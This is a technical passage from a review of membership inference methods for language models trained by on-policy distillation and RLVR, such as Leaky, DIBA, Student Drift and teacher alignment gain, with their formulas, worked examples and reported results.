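This version requires new training runs for every batch of candidates. The offline version takes less compute because it uses only reference models. Its score is the probability that a reference model would be no more confident than the audited one. If the reference models have a mean $\phi$ of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an audited model at 2.0 is two standard deviations above the mean and scores 0.98. If the standard deviation is 2.0, the same difference is only half a standard deviation and the score is 0.69.

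With 256 extra models, LiRA identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss identified none. On a small language model, LiRA identified 1.4% and the plain loss 0.1%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as the leading attack at very low false-positive rates among those that use only a model's outputs. It also finds that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data.

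Few auditors can train 256 models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, get more out of a handful by also comparing the candidate with other examples. Let $R(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under the audited model divided by its average probability under the reference models. The score of their attack, RMIA, is the share of comparison examples $z$ that the candidate beats by a factor of at least $\gamma$:

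$$\text{RMIA}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left(\frac{R(x)}{R(z)} \geq \gamma\right), \qquad R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{audited}}(x)}{\bar{p}_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 and the candidate's ratio is at least as high as those of 90 out of 100 comparison examples, the RMIA score is 0.90. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686, compared with 0.532 for offline LiRA. Using 127 reference models raised RMIA's AUC only to 0.717.

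A score that counts examples has a weakness at strict thresholds, since all candidates that beat every comparison example tie for first place. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with a continuous quantity:

$$\text{InfoRMIA}(x) = \log R(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar{p}_{\text{ref}}(z) \,\|\, p_{\text{audited}}(z)\big)$$

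When an auditor tests many candidates against one model, the KL term is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on $R(x)$. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, InfoRMIA and RMIA had almost the same AUC (0.878 and 0.877 with 1,000 comparison texts), but at an FPR of 0.1% InfoRMIA identified 12.0% of members and RMIA 1.6%. Tao and Shokri also apply the formula to single tokens, with the rest of the vocabulary in place of the comparison texts. The KL term then differs from position to position and affects the ranking.

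### Why the earlier checkpoint is a poor stand-in

The earlier checkpoint requires no training, so Ilic, Stanojevic and Cvejoski (2026) use it in place of reference models in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models*. They argue that the difference between the two checkpoints isolates the effect of training on the dataset, but membership inference concerns the effect of a single record in that dataset.

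Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives a token a probability of 0.20. Training on other mathematics problems raises it to 0.50, and training on the candidate as well raises it to 0.55. Between the checkpoints the log-probability rises by 1.01, of which 0.92 would have happened without the candidate. This shared part would not matter if it raised all scores equally, but it varies between prompts, and the variation can easily hide the 0.10 that the candidate contributed. A reference model already has the shared improvement, so subtracting its log-probability removes most of that variation.

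Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the difference on documents. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own run, with the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as an ideal comparison that no real attacker would have. These are the AUCs for documents that the model saw only once:

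| Comparison | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| None (average log-probability) | 0.519 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.603 |
| Reference model, same data in another order | 0.745 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

A reference model recovered most of the advantage of the ideal comparison, while the earlier checkpoint recovered about a third. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues held out still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token over the ideal comparison, because the run included similar papers. Inserting a particular paper added only 0.023 to this shared gain.

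### Likelihood scores under on-policy distillation

Lu and colleagues trained five students from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, using teachers that had access to a reference answer the students did not. They trained each student separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming, which gave fifteen students to audit. For each of the fifteen, they took the members and non-members from the same dataset.

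The loss on the reference answer barely distinguished members from non-members, with AUCs between 0.502 and 0.559. This is expected, since the student never trains to write the reference answer. Min-K% did no better. The zlib ratio reached AUCs between 0.59 and 0.62 on programming, but the figures were similar across all five students, which suggests that the members' answers may have differed slightly from the non-members' answers to begin with.

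Scoring the student's own responses by likelihood alone was no more useful. Lu and colleagues sampled eight trajectories per record and averaged the token log-probabilities, which gave a mean AUC of 0.529 across the fifteen students. They didn't test TPD, which would probably lose much of its signal at their sampling temperature of 1.1.

### How Leaky works

Their own attack, Leaky, combines the student's trajectories with reference models. The attacker first trains eight reference models from the same starting model, with the same teacher and settings, on similar records that exclude every candidate. The same eight models then serve for all candidates. For each candidate record, the attack goes like this:

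1. Give the student the prompt together with the reference answer, and sample eight trajectories.
2. Remove the reference answer. For each token of each trajectory, compute the log-probability under the student and under all eight reference models, given only the prompt and the preceding tokens.
3. Subtract the highest of the eight reference log-probabilities from the student's.
4. Keep positive gaps as they are, and multiply negative gaps by 0.04.
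5. Average over the tokens of each trajectory, and then over the eight trajectories.

With $S_1, \dots, S_K$ as the reference models, the gap at position $t$ and the score for one trajectory of $n$ tokens are

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_{k} \log \pi_{S_k}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$\text{Leaky} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\max(d_t, 0) - \alpha \max(-d_t, 0)\Big)$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is called the slope. The attack is named after the leaky ReLU, a neural network function that treats positive and negative numbers in this way.

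Suppose a member has gaps of 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, and the slope is 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The member's plain mean is −0.10, and its Leaky score is (0.5 − 0.03 − 0.02 − 0.04)/4, or about +0.10. A non-member with gaps of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 has a plain mean of −0.05 and a Leaky score of about +0.02. The plain mean ranks the non-member higher, but Leaky ranks the member higher because it shrinks the shortfalls at the other three tokens and keeps the large lead at the first.

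Lu and colleagues chose this design after looking at individual tokens in one of the mathematics experiments. The student exceeded all eight reference models at only 7.08% of tokens. If the nine models were interchangeable, each would lead at about 11% of tokens, so a lead alone was not unusual. Large leads, however, were informative: about 83% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from members, compared with 49.3% of those with negative gaps. An average over all tokens mixes these few informative tokens with many that are uninformative about membership.

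The maximum across the eight reference models is a stricter standard than their mean. Reference models vary, so a student can exceed their mean at many positions by chance. To exceed the maximum, it has to exceed all eight models trained without the candidate.

Non-members still get some positive gaps by chance, and these are larger where the models disagree more. Negative gaps also grow with disagreement, so they can provide a rough correction. If the log-probabilities of all nine models follow the same normal distribution, the highest of eight is on average 1.424 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of nine is 1.485 above it. Adding a ninth model therefore raises the maximum by 0.061 on average, which is its expected lead by chance. Its expected negative gap, measured from the highest of the nine, is 1.485 in size. The ratio of the two is 0.041, so subtracting about 4% of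 the size of the negative gaps cancels the lead expected by chance.

Lu and colleagues checked this on a medical student model by treating each reference model in turn as the student and comparing it with the other seven. The correlation between the score and the amount of disagreement was 0.331 with positive gaps alone and 0.011 after the correction.

### Where the improvement comes from

Averaged over the fifteen students, Leaky had an AUC of 0.875 and identified 46.5% of members at an FPR of 1%. Twelve other methods used the reference answer, and picking the best of them for each student gives an average AUC of 0.614. This comparison exaggerates how much Leaky's scoring formula contributes, because the other methods did not have the sampled trajectories. When Lu and colleagues gave them the same trajectories, the best, InfoRMIA, averaged 0.826.

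| Domain | Records in the training run | Times each record came up | InfoRMIA, reference answer | InfoRMIA, trajectories | Leaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 512 | about 8 | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.902 |
| Medical questions | 16,384 | 4 | 0.615 | 0.844 | 0.869 |
| Programming | 8,339 | about 8 | 0.550 | 0.787 | 0.855 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from applying reference models to text the student wrote, and either one alone is nearly useless. Leaky's formula adds about 0.05 to the AUC. The formula matters more at a false positive rate of 1%, where InfoRMIA identified 35% of members using the same trajectories.

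A second comparison keeps the trajectories fixed and changes only the scoring:

| Subtracted from the student's log-probability | Treatment of the gaps | Mean AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | Plain mean | 0.520 | 0.014 |
| Mean of the reference models | Plain mean | 0.801 | 0.282 |
| Mean of the reference models | Negative gaps shrunk | 0.777 | 0.294 |
| Maximum of the reference models | Plain mean | 0.658 | 0.068 |
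| Maximum of the reference models | Negative gaps dropped | 0.843 | 0.431 |
| Maximum of the reference models | Negative gaps shrunk | 0.875 | 0.465 |

The earlier checkpoint fails even more clearly here than in the OLMo experiment. The maximum over the eight reference models also does badly when the gaps are simply averaged. A model that never saw the candidate scores below the best of the eight by an amount that depends on how much the models disagree, so the plain average largely measures disagreement. The maximum becomes useful only when negative gaps get little weight. With the mean of the reference models, both positive and negative gaps carry information, and shrinking the negative ones loses some of it.

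### Text-only access

An interface that returns only text doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker can give the student the prompt and the beginning of a trajectory, ask for one more token under greedy decoding, and check whether it matches the next token of the trajectory. The attacker does the same with the reference models. A position counts +1 if only the student predicted the token, and −0.04 if at least one reference model predicted it and the student did not. All other positions count 0, and the score is the average over all positions. If the student alone is right at 5 positions out of 100, and wrong at 10 where a reference model is right, the score is (5 − 0.4)/100, or 0.046.

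This version averaged an AUC of 0.750 and identified 24% of members at an FPR of 1%. It needed an average of about 4,000 to 8,200 queries per candidate, depending on the student, and an interface that lets the user supply the start of a response. As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced the student with a reference model and got AUCs between 0.474 and 0.541. A difference between the member and non-member texts would have shown up there too, so it can't explain most of the result.

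### Fewer models, other data and no reference answer

Even a single reference model is informative: with one, Leaky's AUC ranged from 0.612 to 0.910 across the fifteen students. Using eight raised the AUC by 0.15 on average, and four gave more than half of the gain on fourteen of the fifteen students.

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained the reference models on records from the same dataset as the members. When they used another mathematics collection, DeepMath-103K, instead, the average AUC for the five mathematics students fell from 0.902 to 0.777, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 45% to 20%. An attacker who knows the subject of the training set but not its source can therefore still detect some members, but fewer than half as many at that FPR. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had already found that RMIA, LiRA and the other attacks they tested on image classifiers all did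 worse when the reference models were trained on a different dataset.

An attacker who has no similar records can have a language model write them. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write new problems and answers based on the candidates, without telling it which ones were members. Attacks using reference models trained on these records were effective in mathematics and medicine but weaker in programming. Lu and colleagues suggest that synthetic programming tasks are harder to get right because both the problem's requirements and the program's structure have to match.

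Someone who owns only a prompt has no reference answer to use in the first step. On the mathematics student built from Qwen3-1.7B, sampling from the prompt alone lowered the AUC from 0.916 to 0.880. This drop is small enough that the attack remains practical for such an owner, though the result comes from one student, whose teacher still had reference answers during training. The source of the trajectories also made little difference. Text from the teacher or from two other Qwen3 models gave AUCs of at least 0.899, while text from the earlier checkpoint gave 0.857.

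### Self-distillation

A developer can also do without a separate teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting student that sees the reference answer. Lu and colleagues compared this with distillation from the larger Qwen3-8B, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and mathematics as the subject:

| Training step | AUC, larger teacher | AUC, self-distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
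| 25 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| 50 | 0.809 | 0.657 |
| 75 | 0.865 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.877 | 0.699 |

Self-distillation leaked less at every step, perhaps because the student starts with the teacher's weights and so needs smaller changes. Both columns rise throughout training, so stopping early reduces the signal.

Li and Wang (2026), in *OP-Print*, attacked self-distilled students without reference models, which they consider too computationally demanding for language models. They compute the student's token probabilities along its own trajectory with and without the reference solution in the prompt, then measure the KL divergence between the two. Training shrinks this divergence on members, so a small value suggests membership. Using the largest divergence in each trajectory, they obtained AUCs between 0.587 and 0.611 on three Qwen3 students trained on mathematics with one form of the loss. Min-K%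 and several entropy scores had AUCs between 0.484 and 0.529. A text-only version, which restarts the student from partial responses and measures how similar the continuations are, scored between 0.554 and 0.575. The training runs differ from those of Lu and colleagues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but avoiding reference models seems to weaken the attack considerably.

### What the attacker has to know and pay

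Leaky assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. To train the reference models, the attacker must know the starting model, the teacher and the training settings, and be able to compute the teacher's next-token probabilities. Lu and colleagues varied the auxiliary data but did not test an attacker who guesses wrong about the teacher or the settings. In their main experiments, they also trained every weight of the students. The attack is much weaker against students trained with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

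The other obstacle is the cost of training eight reference models, since each needs its own distillation run, which took a server with four B200 chips in these experiments. This is affordable for students of up to four billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps, but testing the training data of a large commercial student would mean repeating an expensive run eight times.

A cooperating developer can most easily meet these requirements. A company that suspects a competitor would have to guess the settings and the rest of the training set. An outsider could attempt the attack if the student and teacher are both open and the developer has published the training recipe.

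How often a record appeared in training also limits how widely the results apply. At an FPR of 1%, using a reference model from a run with the same data identified only 3.7% of the documents seen once in the OLMo experiment. For scientific papers, the ideal comparison identified 41% after four exposures and 79% after eight. The students that Lu and colleagues attacked were trained on each record four to eight times, so using each prompt only once may leave a much weaker trace.

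## How far the student moved between checkpoints

An auditor who can't train reference models may still have an earlier checkpoint of the student, and can run a candidate prompt through both checkpoints to measure how much the responses and their probabilities changed. Training on a prompt should change the model's behaviour on it more than training on other prompts does. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's likelihood, which is one way to measure this change, failed on the students that Lu and colleagues attacked. A fuller set of measurements works fairly well on models trained with RLVR, but on distilled students the results range from moderate to no better than guessing.

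### What reinforcement learning changes on a prompt

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete version of the idea, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA). The method was developed for RLVR, where there is again no fixed answer to test.

Liu and colleagues audited models trained with two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and an automatic checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

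$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has almost no effect on the weights. GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from the earlier checkpoint. DAPO drops this penalty and skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

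After training on a prompt, the model may solve it more often than the earlier checkpoint did and may assign different token probabilities.

### DIBA's features

The auditor samples eight responses from each checkpoint at a temperature of 0.5 and computes five features:

| Feature | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Later success rate | Share of the later checkpoint's responses that pass the checker |
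| Earlier success rate | Share of the earlier checkpoint's responses that pass |
| Divergence | Average k3 estimate (below) over the tokens of the later checkpoint's responses |
| Log-likelihood ratio | Log-likelihood of each of those responses under the later checkpoint minus that under the earlier one, averaged |
| zlib-normalised ratio | The same difference divided by the response's length after zlib compression, averaged |

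The k3 estimate approximates the KL divergence between the checkpoints using only the tokens that the model actually wrote. For one such token, let $r_t$ be its probability under the earlier checkpoint divided by its probability under the later one:

$$k_3 = r_t - \log r_t - 1, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{later}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Then $r_t$ is 0.5 and k3 is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. If training lowered another token's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, $r_t$ is 2 and k3 is 2 − 0.693 − 1 = 0.307. k3 is never negative, so the two values cannot cancel, and they sum to 0.5. In the log-likelihood ratio, the same two changes contribute +0.693 and −0.693, which cancel.

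The average of k3 over tokens sampled from the later checkpoint equals the KL divergence. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens whose probabilities went from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2, the first token has a k3 of 0.193 and the second 0.901. Weighted by the later probabilities, the average is 0.8 × 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.901 = 0.335, the same as the exact divergence. The auditor needs the probability of only one token per position, not of the whole vocabulary. In DIBA the match is approximate, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks probable tokens more often than the model's own probabilities would.

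A classifier combines the five features into one score. It consists of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The auditor needs prompts whose membership is known to fit the classifier. DIBA also requires token probabilities from both checkpoints and a way to check answers, but it doesn't need gradients or training logs.

### Results on models trained with RLVR

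Liu and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 60 passes over the member prompts. They took members and non-members from the test split of MATH, a collection of competition problems, so both groups came from the same source. For comparison, they adapted thirteen scores from earlier work, most of them based on likelihood. Some used a reference answer, others used the model's own responses, and several subtracted the earlier checkpoint's score.

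The table compares DIBA with the best of the thirteen for each model and measure:

| Model and algorithm | AUC, best adapted score | AUC, DIBA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, best adapted score | TPR at 0.1% FPR, DIBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.588 | 0.713 | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.606 | 0.835 | 1.1% | 15.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.598 | 0.749 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.645 | 0.819 | 1.6% | 10.7% |

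DIBA did better on every model and measure, and it worked better on models trained with DAPO than on those trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DAPO trains more effectively and so changes the model's behaviour more. Model size made no consistent difference. The TPRs are less certain than the AUCs. The evaluation used only 508 prompts, so an FPR of 0.1% allows no false positives, and one unusual non-member can lower the TPR considerably.

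One of the thirteen scores, which compares the two checkpoints' losses on the model's own responses, is nearly the same measurement as DIBA's log-likelihood ratio. Alone, it had AUCs between 0.504 and 0.571, so the likelihood ratio can't explain most of DIBA's success.

DIBA also had AUCs of about 0.7 on geometry problems with diagrams, on instructions with detailed constraints and on tasks that involve calling software tools.

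### Success rates and low false-positive rates

The success rate at the later checkpoint had the highest AUC of any single feature. Training improves performance on non-members too, but usually by less, so across many prompts a higher success rate is reasonable evidence of membership.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the later success rate alone identified almost no members for the 7B model trained with GRPO. This rate has only nine possible values, from 0 out of 8 to 8 out of 8. If one non-member reaches 8 out of 8, no threshold can flag the members with that score without also flagging the non-member. Easy problems make this likely, because the model may have solved them before training. Divergence was the best single feature at very low false-positive rates. It has no upper limit, so a few members can exceed every non-member.

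An ablation suggests that divergence matters less once the classifier has both success rates. Liu and colleagues removed the features one after another and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The TPR before any features were removed matches that of the 3B model trained with DAPO.

| Features left in the classifier | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- |
| All five | 15.4% |
| Without the zlib-normalised ratio | 15.3% |
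| Also without divergence | 14.6% |
| Also without the log-likelihood ratio | 11.4% |
| Later success rate only | 0.0% |

The two success rates together retained about three quarters of the original TPR. Many non-members may end at 8 out of 8, but few are likely to start near zero and rise that far. Even the reward part of the signal therefore requires a comparison with the earlier checkpoint.

Whether the members identified at this threshold had high or low divergence also depended on the model. For three of the four models, they typically had a higher divergence than 80% of non-members. For the 3B model trained with DAPO, their divergence was unusually low. A classifier fitted on labelled prompts can learn either pattern, but an auditor without labels wouldn't know whether to flag large changes or small ones.

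### How the signal grows

Early in training, the model succeeded about equally often on members and non-members, and DIBA performed close to chance. Its AUC rose as the gap between the two success rates widened. After 60 passes, with 16 responses per pass, a prompt could have contributed 960 responses to training. That is far more training per prompt than in the distillation experiments described so far, and it probably explains much of DIBA's success.

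A much shorter run shows how small the effect can be at the start. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 mathematics prompts, 64 of which they used as members in the audit. They sampled 32 responses for each member and for each of 64 non-members, before training and after 20 steps, or about two passes:

| | Before training | After training |
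| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate on members | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| Success rate on non-members | 13.2% | 8.8% |

The gap widened from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the final gap, 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of the widening came from the drop on non-members, which may be partly due to chance because the sample is small. The groups differ on average, but an auditor could not use this difference to identify many individual prompts.

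### Student Drift

On-policy distillation has no reward for correct answers, and its loss changes the student even on prompts the student already solves. Yang and colleagues also point out that an outside auditor doesn't observe the information DIBA's reward features require. They therefore keep only the change in the student's probabilities. An auditor who knows the correct answers could still compute success rates, but distillation doesn't directly train the student to raise them.

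Their measure, Student Drift (SD), averages the KL divergence between the checkpoints over $R$ responses from the later checkpoint, where response $j$ has $n_j$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{SD}(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t=1}^{n_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{later}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(j)}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{earlier}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(j)}_{<t})\big)$$

Yang and colleagues used ten responses of at most 128 tokens. Their auditor has the full probabilities, so each term is exact. In the two-token example above, the divergence is 0.335 whichever token the student writes, whereas k3 would give 0.193 or 0.901. Student Drift is therefore less noisy than DIBA's divergence feature, but it requires more access.

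Student Drift was tested on three students, each trained on 1,000 MATH prompts. The test measured how much adding Student Drift improved a logistic regression that already used two confidence scores, which were versions of zlib and Min-K% that subtract the earlier checkpoint's log-probabilities.

| Student | AUC, confidence scores | AUC, with Student Drift | TPR at 1% FPR, confidence scores | TPR at 1% FPR, with Student Drift |
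| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.727 | 0.772 | 16.8% | 24.0% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 0.801 | 0.803 | 20.4% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.729 | 0.742 | 7.6% | 9.8% |

Student Drift raised the AUC by 0.045 for Qwen, 0.002 for InternLM and 0.013 for Gemma. At an FPR of 0.1%, the three TPRs were still only 4.4%, 0.2% and 0.4%.

The confidence scores already compare the two checkpoints, so they contain part of what Student Drift measures. The ablation shows how much the size of the change adds to these scores, but doesn't give the AUC of Student Drift alone. The small gains therefore don't mean that the change between checkpoints is uninformative here.

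The size of the change is a poor guide to membership because many things can cause it. Suppose the student learns the teacher's habit of opening every solution by restating the problem. The student's probabilities will then change at the start of its answers to members and non-members alike. The change may be largest on prompts where the student used to begin differently, whether or not they were in the training set. Yang and colleagues get a larger improvement from teacher alignment gain, which measures whether the change brought the student closer to the teacher.

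### DIBA on fifteen distilled students

Lu and colleagues ran DIBA on their fifteen students, including success rates wherever they could compute them. They sampled eight responses from each checkpoint and fitted the classifier on labelled members and non-members, always scoring prompts it had not been fitted on. For programming, they set both success rates to zero, so the classifier could use only the changes in probability.

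| Domain | Success rates used | Lowest AUC | Mean AUC | Highest AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.513 |
| Medical questions | Yes | 0.518 | 0.579 | 0.623 |
| Programming | No | 0.484 | 0.538 | 0.570 |

With 512 members and 512 non-members, an AUC can vary by about 0.02 by chance, so the mathematics results are no better than guessing. The medical results are mostly better than chance but still weak. At an FPR of 1%, DIBA never identified more than 3.9% of members.

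Losing the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier had success rates for mathematics and still failed. The medical questions may be easier because each has one correct letter out of four. A student could learn that letter more easily than a long derivation, and the success rate would reflect it. Lu and colleagues don't report the features separately, so this is a guess.

### What explains the gap

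The best-supported explanation is still that the earlier checkpoint lacks the improvement that all prompts share. When Lu and colleagues replaced only that checkpoint's log-probabilities with the mean from the eight reference models, the AUC for the mathematics student built from Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.513 to 0.853.

However, Yang and colleagues also used the earlier checkpoint and obtained AUCs between 0.742 and 0.803 with Student Drift and the two confidence scores. Their experiments differ from those of Lu and colleagues in several ways that could matter:

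| | RLVR, Liu and colleagues | Distillation, Yang and colleagues | Distillation, Lu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes over each prompt | 60 | 10 | 4 to 8 |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA matrices | All |
| Reference answer in the teacher's input | No teacher | No | Yes |
| AUC from comparing checkpoints | 0.713 to 0.835 | 0.742 to 0.803 | 0.472 to 0.623 |

The number of passes probably helps explain DIBA's results under RLVR, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two distillation studies well, since ten passes is only slightly more than the eight that the mathematics students received. LoRA is also an unlikely reason for the higher AUCs, because Leaky identified fewer members when Lu and colleagues used LoRA instead of full training.

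Response length is a more plausible reason. Yang and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens in both training and the audit, so every update came from the opening tokens that they later examined. Lu and colleagues used much longer trajectories, where averaging can hide a strong effect at a few tokens.

The students may also have changed by different amounts. Yang and colleagues' Qwen student improved from 65.3% to 84.3% on MATH, while Lu and colleagues' mathematics students gained between 2 and 11 percentage points on AIME 2024, which is harder. These gains are hard to compare because the tests differ, but a student that changed more had more opportunity to change differently on members and non-members.

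Neither distillation study varies just response length or just training strength, so the cause of the difference is still uncertain. Checkpoint drift working well on one student is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Traces in the activations

Responses and token probabilities might not reveal everything that a model retains from training. Some researchers therefore look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a prompt. The two such studies below concern RLVR and don't include distilled students.

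Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, start from the idea that a memorised question should react unusually when key information is missing. Their method needs the model's weights and some known non-members, but not the earlier checkpoint:

1. A language model writes several questions similar to the candidate.
2. The auditor blanks out important information in the candidate and in each similar question, and records how the activations change at every layer.
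3. The first measure compares the size of the candidate's change with the changes for the similar questions.
4. The second measures whether the candidate's activations move in the same direction as the average for the similar questions.
5. For the third, the auditor paraphrases each blanked question several times and compares how much the activations vary.
6. The final score averages the three measures over all layers, after standardising them against known non-members.

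The first measure is $(S_0 - \mu_S)/\sigma_S$, where $S_0$ is the size of the candidate's change, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change sizes for the similar questions. If the candidate moves by 8 units and the similar questions move by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the measure is 2.

| Model | LaRA | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
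| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Olmo | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

These AUCs come from three public models, with only 30 members and 30 non-members for each, so they are very uncertain. In a later Eurus checkpoint, LaRA identified 15% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59%.

The members were also easier than the non-members, which all came from AIME 2026. Before RLVR training, Eurus's base model could solve 8 of the 30 members in five attempts but only 1 of the 30 non-members. Some of LaRA's apparent success could therefore reflect this difference in difficulty. Gwak and colleagues address this with a second test that draws members and non-members from the same source. In that test, LaRA's AUCs ranged from 0.781 to 0.821 for LIMR and from 0.622 to 0.724 for Eurus. These results are better evidence that activations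 can reveal membership, at least in LIMR.

The explanation for the signal is less convincing. In the score, closer alignment with the similar questions, the second measure, counts as a sign of membership. But Gwak and colleagues report in their layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR that members have lower alignment than non-members.

Dai and colleagues found that their short GRPO run left almost no trace in the activations. At each layer, they trained a linear predictor to recover the next token of the reference solution from the activations, which measures how much information about the solution is present. They also passed the activations directly through the model's output layer, which measures how much of that information the model can readily use. For both measures, they subtracted the average change on non-members from the average change on members.

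| Training | Extra gain on members, linear predictor | Extra gain on members, model's output layer | AUC of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.042 | 0.182 | 0.908 |
| RLVR | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.494 |

The gains are in average log-probability per token at the deep layers. RLVR changed the model, and the loss on members' reference solutions rose by 0.56. The loss rose almost exactly as much on non-members, so neither the loss nor the activations separated the two groups.

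Both measures test for the reference solution, which RLVR never used. The model could have retained something about its own successful responses that these measures would not detect. Success rates in the same run, which depend on those responses, differed between members and non-members.

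## Movement toward the teacher as a membership signal

Distillation pushes the student toward the teacher, so an auditor can measure the direction of the student's change as well as its size. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens. The earlier checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Here are two ways the student might move:

| Later checkpoint | Checkpoint drift | KL divergence from the teacher, before | KL divergence from the teacher, after | Teacher alignment gain |
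| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.5108 | 0.0444 | +0.466 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.5108 | 1.3627 | −0.852 |

Teacher alignment gain (TAG) is the student's divergence from the teacher before training minus its divergence after training. Two changes to the student can have the same drift even if only one brings it closer to the teacher, and TAG is positive only for that one.

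Yang and colleagues built their method, Policy Alignment Membership Auditing (PAMA), around this difference. On their Qwen student, adding TAG to two confidence scores and Student Drift raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.879. However, they fitted PAMA on hundreds of prompts they knew were in the training run, and few outside auditors would have such a list.

### Why members should gain more

Let $D_x(\theta)$ be the teacher loss on prompt $x$, defined as the average KL divergence between a student with weights $\theta$ and the teacher on responses generated by the earlier checkpoint. The gradient of this loss at the earlier checkpoint, $g_x$, is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Moving the weights along $-g_x$ therefore lowers the loss fastest.

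Suppose the first training step uses all $N$ prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, with a learning rate of $\eta$. The change in the weights is

$$\delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} g_{x'}$$

Projecting this step onto the candidate's own descent direction estimates how much the step lowers the teacher loss on the candidate:

$$-g_x \cdot \delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[x \in \mathcal{D}]\,\|g_x\|^2 \;+ \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{D},\, x' \neq x} g_x \cdot g_{x'}\Big)$$

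The first term is the candidate's effect on itself. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in \mathcal{D}]$ is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, and a squared length is never negative, so membership can raise the total but never lower it. The sum is the cross-prompt term, the combined effect of all the other training prompts. It can be positive or negative, because training on one prompt can move the student toward or away from the teacher on another.

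The self term is only one of about $N$ contributions. Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts, every gradient has length 1, and the product of any two different gradients is 0.01. Leaving out the factor $\eta/N$, a member scores 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99 and a non-member scores 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.00, so the member ranks higher. But if another non-member's products with the training gradients average 0.012, that prompt scores 12.00 and outranks the member.

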